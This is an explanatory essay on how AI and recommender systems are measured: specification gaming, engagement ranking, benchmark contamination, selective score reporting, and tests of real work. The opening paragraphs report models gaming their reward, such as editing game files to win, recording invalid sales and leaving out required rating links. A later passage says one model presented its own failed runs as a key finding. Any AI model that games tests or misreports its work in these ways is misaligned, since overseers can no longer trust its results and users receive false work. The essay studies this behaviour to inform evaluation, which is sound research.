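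The instructions told the models to win and to look around the system first, so a model might reasonably have concluded that any method was acceptable. Tic-tac-toe results also suggest that the prompt's wording matters a great deal. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini made only ordinary moves with a prompt labelled "blank", but edited the game's files in 80% of runs with one labelled "creative". The chess and tic-tac-toe results show that models can find these shortcuts, but are weaker evidence that models knowingly act against their users' wishes.

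In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested for similar behaviour outside games. In one of their eight settings, the model works in sales and can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, it works in customer service and must send every customer a link to rate the conversation, but might leave the link out when the customer is angry. Every model they tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models did so least often.

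They also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. This training increased the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%, even though the test settings differed from the training tasks. Models that have learned to pursue a score in training therefore seem to do the same elsewhere. Telling the models not to exploit a particular weakness reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. These models are no longer the newest, but in a July 2026 evaluation, agents tried to find out how the test would score them.

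### YouTube and Facebook change their targets

Recommenders on large platforms optimise proxies for what billions of people want to see. YouTube used to favour videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so in 2012 it switched its emphasis to watch time. Here are three imaginary videos that YouTube recommends to 1,000 people each:

| | Clicks | Average minutes watched | Total minutes | Viewers glad they watched |
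|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Short, useful video | 40 | 5 | 200 | 35 |
| Long, padded video | 40 | 12 | 480 | 15 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first and ranking by watch time puts the padded one first, though viewers get the most from the short one. Watch time is still the better proxy here because it ranks the short video above the misleading one. But it gives people a reason to make longer videos. YouTube later began surveying viewers about which videos they valued, and trained its system to predict their answers.

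In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to promote "meaningful social interactions". It was concerned that people were passively watching videos instead of talking with friends, so it gave more weight to comments, shares and emoji reactions. But people also comment and share when they are angry. In internal documents that journalists published in 2021, Facebook staff warned that publishers and political parties were posting more divisive material because it now spread further. For a time, an "angry" reaction counted five times as much as a like, but by late 2020 Facebook had cut its weight to zero.

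The documents are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because politics was also changing in those years. Still, they describe a plausible mechanism, in which posters learn what the ranking rewards and supply more of it. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) mathematically models a related loop, in which the ranking and users' behaviour affect each other.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

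Measuring the effect of engagement ranking requires separating it from people's own choices, since a feed may be angry because its user follows angry accounts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in the United States, recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

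Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and answered whether they wanted to see tweets like this one. For political tweets, they also judged hostility towards the opposing side. The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
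| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average tweet in Twitter's ranking was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed. A difference of 0.06 would put the average tweet ahead of only about 52%.

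Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. But that feed gave users only slightly more of what they said they wanted overall, and less of it in politics. Engagement therefore had some value as a proxy, but ranking by it also made the feed much angrier, which users had not asked for.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the audit covered about two weeks. A more recent study of the platform, now called X, also found that its ranking prioritises engagement. 404 Media (2026) reports that self-described Democrats in this study received more "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger), for reasons that remain unclear.

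### Do these feeds change people's attitudes?

Showing people angrier posts doesn't necessarily make them more hostile to their political opponents. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues ran a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for some users. As Milli and colleagues report, this had no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike the other political side. In a related experiment, removing reshared posts from people's feeds had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions.

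These results don't contradict the Twitter audit, which measured something different. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after reading a particular tweet, and those feelings may fade. Guess and colleagues measured general attitudes up to three months after the experiment began, when people had also been getting political news from many other places. The experiments changed the feed for too few people to affect what politicians and publishers post, so they can't rule out broader effects from changing it for everyone.

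The experiments weaken the claim that engagement ranking strongly affects political attitudes. They don't show that engagement is a good measure of what users value, because a feed can waste people's time without changing their politics.

### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform could instead rank posts by users' stated preferences. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting feeds contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

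The fall in hostility was less encouraging than it seems because it came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also included fewer tweets from political opponents. Milli and colleagues then tried ranking the less hostile tweet higher when a person liked two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side than the other two feeds did.

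The simulation had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so it may underestimate what a platform could do with its full supply of posts. Ranking by stated preference is harder in practice, because most people rarely answer surveys or press a "not interested" button. A platform would have to predict the missing answers, and its predictions would be another proxy that optimisation could distort.

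Other remedies limit the influence of particular posts or people. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement feed, a chronological feed and a "diversified extremity" feed. The last lowered the ranking of people who post extremely often, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The new feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they still enjoyed using the platform. However, two months is a short time for posters to adapt, and on a permanent feed they would have more reason to learn how the new ranking identifies constructive posts.

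## How much do reused and leaked tests inflate scores?

A benchmark score can also be too high in a simpler sense, when the system would do worse on new questions of the same kind. There are four common causes, which resemble things that happen with school exams:

- *Adaptive overfitting* comes from choosing systems by their repeated results on one test set, like a student who resits the same exam until the mark looks good.
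- *Contamination* means that a model's training data contains test items or close copies, as if a student had seen the exam paper.
- *Training for the test task* means practising the kind of question the test asks, as students do with past papers. It isn't cheating.
- *Selective reporting* means running a test in several ways and publishing only the best result.

### The luckiest of 1,000 systems

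Suppose 1,000 systems guess the answers to yes-or-no questions, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. On a test with n questions, luck alone spreads out their scores:

standard deviation = √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

As in the earlier example of 1,000 candidate programs, the highest score is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

| Questions | Standard deviation | Best score among 1,000 systems |
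|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | about 66% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | about 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | about 51.6% |

The winner's score is about 16 points too high on a test of 100 questions, but only 1.6 points too high on a test of 10,000. On new questions, its score would fall to about 50%.

Developers can inflate a score much further if they learn from each result. If a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and reports exact scores, a developer could change one answer per submission, see whether the score rises, and know every answer after about 100 submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that prevents this by showing a new score only when it clearly beats the developer's previous best, so most submissions reveal almost nothing.

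### ImageNet and Kaggle

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers on the same few test sets, so many expected serious adaptive overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked by building a new test for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They took 10,000 new photos from the original source, the photo site Flickr, and had online workers check them in the same way as before. These are four of the models they tested, from oldest to newest:

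| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested existing image classifiers on new photos collected to match the original test. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, equal to about five years of progress, but the models' ranking hardly changed. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old photos, the newer models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning. Instead, models that scored higher on the original test lost slightly less, with each extra point on that test matched by about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the figure was about 1.7.

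Recht and colleagues think the new photos were probably harder. They made three versions of the new test, which differed in how many workers had agreed that a photo showed the object on its label. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least agreement and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most, though all the labels were correct. Differences in agreement don't fully explain the drop, because the version with the least agreement was the closest to the original test's level of agreement. The experiment couldn't detect overfitting that had raised every model's score by the same amount.

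Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner comparison. Kaggle usually splits a test set at random into a public part, which gives contestants a score after each submission, and a private part, which decides the winner, so the two parts should be equally hard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little adaptive overfitting. Even among the top 10% of entries in the four busiest competitions scored on accuracy, public scores were at most about one point too high.

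Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had larger gaps. Three had a public or private test set of only 90 to 209 items, one used recordings from only seven people, and one had a split that wasn't properly random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. The busiest competition had 35,247 submissions but about 249,000 public test items. By the formula above, the best of that many guessing systems would score only about 0.4 points too high. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of competitions, found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

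Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why adaptive overfitting was so small. Researchers may in effect follow Blum and Hardt's rule, since they mostly build on methods that clearly beat the previous best. The models may also be too similar for one to score much higher than the others by luck. The 1,000 guessing systems made independent mistakes, but real image classifiers tend to get the same pictures wrong, so testing 1,000 of them gives far fewer than 1,000 chances of a lucky score.

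### When the test is in the training data

Image classifiers learned from a fixed set of photos separate from the test, but language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, which may include benchmark questions, their answers and discussions of both. Developers often remove training text that shares long runs of words with a test, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that such filters miss paraphrases. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should publish the overlap between their training data and any public test they report scores on.

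One way to measure the effect is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K's school maths problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new problems were no harder.

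Some models, including several from the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models could do some of the maths, and Phi-2, which scored 6 points lower, still solved more than half of the new problems.

Contamination explains only part of these drops. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text, a sign that they had trained on it, tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having trained on the text. The Llemma models hardly overfitted, even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

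### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model gets the code and a description of a fault, and its fix must pass hidden tests. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI then investigated what was holding models back. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

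That percentage is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who had never seen the original fixes might therefore score only about 84%, while a model that had memorized them could score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

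OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, saying that gains increasingly reflected exposure to it during training. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this exposure added. The faulty tests lower scores, so a model's overall score could be either too high or too low.

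OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation because an audit found that about 30% of the problems were broken. A model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken problems. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, and in others a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

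### Practising for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the effect of practice on 56 language models that had not yet been trained as chatbots. From late 2023, developers increasingly reported adding question-and-answer exercises to a model's early training, or choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores. Models trained after November 2023 did much better than older models trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice, using other multiple-choice questions for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and other maths problems for GSM8K.

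| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead at first | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer models' lead after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models' gain from practice, in a separate experiment | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |

The newer models' lead almost disappeared, and the remaining half-point was not statistically significant. The older models had apparently lacked practice more than ability.

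Memorised answers probably don't explain the original lead. On two other tests, ARC-Challenge (unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag, the researchers first measured which answer a model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models had a lead like the one on MMLU. If they had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats.

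Language models could still have been improving despite these results, because the comparison adjusts for the amount of computation and newer models often use more. Practice on maths problems can also make a model more useful, since people want help with them. But most of the 19-point lead did not reflect better general reasoning.

Practice can also raise scores on a private test that nobody has leaked. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues argue in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, because the private puzzles resemble the public ones. Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour numbering shows that it had learned the format, but Chollet and colleagues couldn't determine how much this had raised scores.

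### Choosing which score to publish

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, turns people's votes between anonymous answers into Elo-like ratings. Users can ask anything, which should make the test hard to memorise. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best rating. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

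The researchers entered two identical copies of one model to find out how much luck could contribute. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10. The highest-rated of 27 identical copies would therefore be rated about 20 points too high on average. The paper's own simulation gives conflicting figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of votes, but it can move a model up several places. Real versions also differ in quality, so the highest-rated one will often be better as well as luckier.

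Companies whose models appear more often also collect more of the questions that people ask. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, by Singh and colleagues' estimate. To see whether such data would help, the team trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. An AI judge then compared their answers to Arena questions with those of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B:

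| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. The model had become better at answering Arena questions, which some users would appreciate, but not general knowledge questions. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and so had an interest in the outcome. The researchers recommend that the site publish every score, including scores for private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

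A company can also choose between results on its own tests. OpenAI changed several figures in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after first publishing it on 3 September, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. The hallucination rate is how often a model makes things up, so lower is better:

| | First version | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
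| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, maths | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maths | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's maths score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 briefly doubled. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates, and that most results vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. Some changes favoured Fable 5.1, such as a rise in its score on a health benchmark. The changes alone don't show that OpenAI was trying to mislead anyone.

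Readers still couldn't tell how much the changes mattered. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document left out the number of questions in the hallucination test. With 500 questions, chance could easily move a rate of 4.2% by about 1.8 points either way, but with 5,000, by only about 0.6. OpenAI did disclose that it reports each model's highest score at any reasoning effort. On ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own memory features, Astra's scores at six effort settings averaged 98.3%, so publishing the highest, 99.9%, added 1.6 points.

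Meta denied reports that it had published results for Llama 4 from a version of the model that the public couldn't use. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

### Keeping the test secret

Evaluators can reduce contamination by hiding the test, but to test a commercial model they usually have to send it the questions over the internet, and the company could save them. One of ARC-AGI-3's designers told Push to Talk that the benchmark's semi-private games have a small chance of leaking this way, while the fully private ones run only on the foundation's own servers. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to companies, so they held back a few extra problems. If a model later does much better on the problems they sent than on the ones they held back, the test has probably leaked.

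Each reported score reveals a little about a test, even if its questions stay secret. By 2024, ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If those scores had come from 10,000 guessing systems like the ones above, the best would have scored about 19 points above its true accuracy. Real entries were probably much more alike, which would make the inflation smaller. Still, 100 puzzles is far fewer than the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggest.

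Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that don't fully disclose how they test models. If the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified had been secret, outside engineers couldn't have checked whether the tests were fair.

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) works like Epoch's Chess Puzzles, but its 100 positions come from a variant of a well-known game that Epoch doesn't name. The model has to see the position to choose a move, so a company that saved the questions could probably work out the game. But other developers can't generate millions of practice positions, as they could for chess, because they don't know what the game is.

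Comparing a model's scores on chess and the mystery game could reveal special training for chess. A model might do worse on the mystery game because that game is harder, so the sign of special training would be a much larger gap than other models have. With only 100 puzzles in each test, chance could produce a difference of about 14 points between two scores near 50%, so only heavy chess training would be detectable.

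## How do high-scoring models do on open-ended work?

A model can score well on a secret, carefully written test and still disappoint someone who gives it real work. Researchers can check for this directly by giving models such work and grading the results as they would a colleague's.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

Epoch AI tested AI models on tasks its own staff carry out. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an early test in which one researcher tried to hand over parts of his job and the AI failed every task. In October 2026 the group reported a larger study of six leading models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the study's 11 tasks under five headings: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about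 as much background as a new employee, and had one attempt per task with no human help.

Epoch scored the work against the requirements an employee would have to meet, so a score of 100% would mean the model could safely automate the task. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

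The models may score 65% by meeting the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that they are 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, a report might have 20 requirements, of which 13 are things like labelled axes and correct sums, and seven depend on understanding the question. A model that met only the first 13 would score 65%, but someone would still have to redo the analysis.

Astra made one of its mistakes while running a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Although Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, it produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Astra and Fable 5.1 did better at coding and data analysis. Epoch had already dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right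 the first time, and the group now partly automates that step.

In November, Hong reported a second round with six newer models, none of which met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

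Luck makes the 17-point gap uncertain. Suppose luck typically moves a model's score on a single task by 20 points. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, as in the October study, luck alone would typically move the difference between two models' averages by about 8.5 points. A gap of 17 is twice that, so it's probably real, but its size could easily be off by half.

The same two models rank in the opposite order on another test of professional work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a benchmark covering the 11 fields they consider most valuable for advanced AI, including chip design, law and biology. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark launched on 2 November. Later that month, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its 206 tasks, though they thought the model was poor at software engineering.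 They called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. Neither test therefore fully measures the range of abilities in "real work", and which model is better may depend on the job.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, describes tasks by how long they take a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it estimates the human time for each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The curve can be written like this:

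chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here, t is the time a person needs for a task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It describes the difficulty of the task, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish a task that takes a person 27 hours much faster, or fail at it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

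Half the time is not often enough for most jobs. With an illustrative b of 1, a horizon of 27 hours would imply:

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 99% | 16 minutes |

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

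The trend is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, writing on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's estimates of those times were consistently too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be between 12 and 62 hours. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could affect the trend too, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data.

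### Work without an answer key

Long tasks take a lot of skilled work to measure, even when the answers can be checked. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. When a task also needs judgement, METR has to decide what counts as success.

METR included some open-ended tasks in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, one task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. A task that every current model fails can't be used to measure how fast models are approaching success.

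One reason for the difference is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where software can supply the reward, and software can score a program or a sum much more easily than a choice of research topic. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

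Ordinary work may also be messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google observed when their staff used AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the OpenAI ratio held generally, a model with a 33-hour horizon on benchmarks would have a horizon of about an hour on OpenAI's everyday research work.

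Naam's ratios are rough because he estimated the benchmark horizons from models' general capability scores instead of measuring them, and the companies may not count successes the way METR does. A large gap is still plausible, because METR chooses tasks with clear instructions that a person can start without prior context, while a colleague's request often depends on months of shared history.

### Would the maintainer accept the code?

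Programming shows the gap between passing a check and doing good work, because software can test the code and a person can then review it. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them, but METR found that none of the passing solutions was ready to merge. Problems included missing documentation or tests and code that didn't follow the project's style. METR estimated that fixing a typical solution would take 20 to 30 minutes.

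The model was already old by 2026, and 18 tasks are few, but the problem outlasted it. Towards AI's *TAI #209* gives these results for Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026:

| Benchmark | Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80% |
| FrontierCode Diamond | 29.3% |

SWE-bench grades a fix by running tests. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the stricter grading may account for only part of the 66-point gap. Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified should also limit scores to about 84%. Fable 5 scored 95%, so it probably remembered or guessed some of what those tests required.

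Models have also improved on the stricter standard. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond, more than double Opus 4.8's 13.4%. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and in November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The two versions differ, so the gap between Fable 5's score and Fable 5.2's doesn't measure progress, but a model that produces mergeable code about half the time is far ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

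People who use the models at work can be more enthusiastic than these scores suggest. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tried GPT-6 Astra on every practical task its writers could think of and described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Its writers could presumably correct the model and try again, whereas Epoch allowed only one attempt, without help.

The Remote Labor Index applies a client's standard to other kinds of work. It uses 240 projects in 23 fields that freelancers had completed, and counts how many an AI agent finishes to an acceptable standard. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues cites early results in which the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. In 45.6% of the failures the work fell below a professional standard, and in 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed. Those figures are out of date.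 In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) pointed to an update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the index.

### Right once and right every time

An employer also needs to know how often a model fails at things it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), from researchers at Google, measures this with 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

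Small error rates compound over a long task. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get five steps in a row right 86% of the time, but 100 steps only 5% of the time. Real agents do better when they detect and correct their mistakes. Astra's pilot experiment went wrong because Astra didn't detect its own mistake.

### Proofs of famous conjectures

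In mathematics, AI has done more than its high scores suggested, whereas in the results above such scores seem to overstate what it can do. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

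In the same month, OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces in the atomic nucleus. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the computer-checked version. Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics that month, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

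Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so a model's proof of it is strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what they have read. Nobody would have predicted the proof from a top score of 12% on GDPx, or from models' inability to design a test METR's staff would use.

Finding the proof was only partly open-ended work. Nobody could list the possible approaches in advance, and someone had to choose among them. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But the goal was an exact statement that mathematicians had agreed on long ago, and Lean could check whether the proof was correct. Epoch's research tasks had neither advantage.

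A reliable check changes how good a model has to be. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 100. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

If 1% of a model's attempts succeed, a program that checks proofs can easily find a good one. Without such a check, someone has to read 500 drafts to find about five good ones. A model with the same success rate on both tasks can therefore settle a famous conjecture but be of no use for planning an experiment. Attempts at the same problem tend to fail for the same reasons, so repeated tries help less than the success rate suggests, but they are still much more useful when a computer can reject the failures.

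Laboratory tests can also identify which of a model's outputs work, though more slowly. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of 322 proteins made from GPT-6.2's designs attached to their intended targets. That 11% success rate would be unacceptable for an analyst's reports, but the 35 working proteins are valuable to a biologist because the experiment shows which ones they are.

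Lean confirms that each step of a proof follows from the last, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended question, which takes particular care when the question comes from physics. The famous proofs are also a selected sample, because companies announce the problems their models solve and have little reason to list the ones they don't. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a success rate to compare with the scores on office work.

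### Game scores beside work scores

Three recent models have results on both games and Epoch's work tasks. The Slay the Spire win rates come from Mantell and Stewart. A dash marks a missing score.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 62.7% | 70.3% | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's memory features | 99.9% | 100% | – |
| Slay the Spire, easiest setting | 98% | – | – |
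| Slay the Spire, hardest setting | 17% | – | – |
| Epoch's work tasks | 65% | 65% | 82% |

GPT-6 Astra's game scores range from 17% to 99.9%, depending on the game, the difficulty and the harness, so the closeness of its 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 to its 65% on work tasks is not meaningful. Across game and work benchmarks, we can compare only the order of the models or the change in score from one model to the next.

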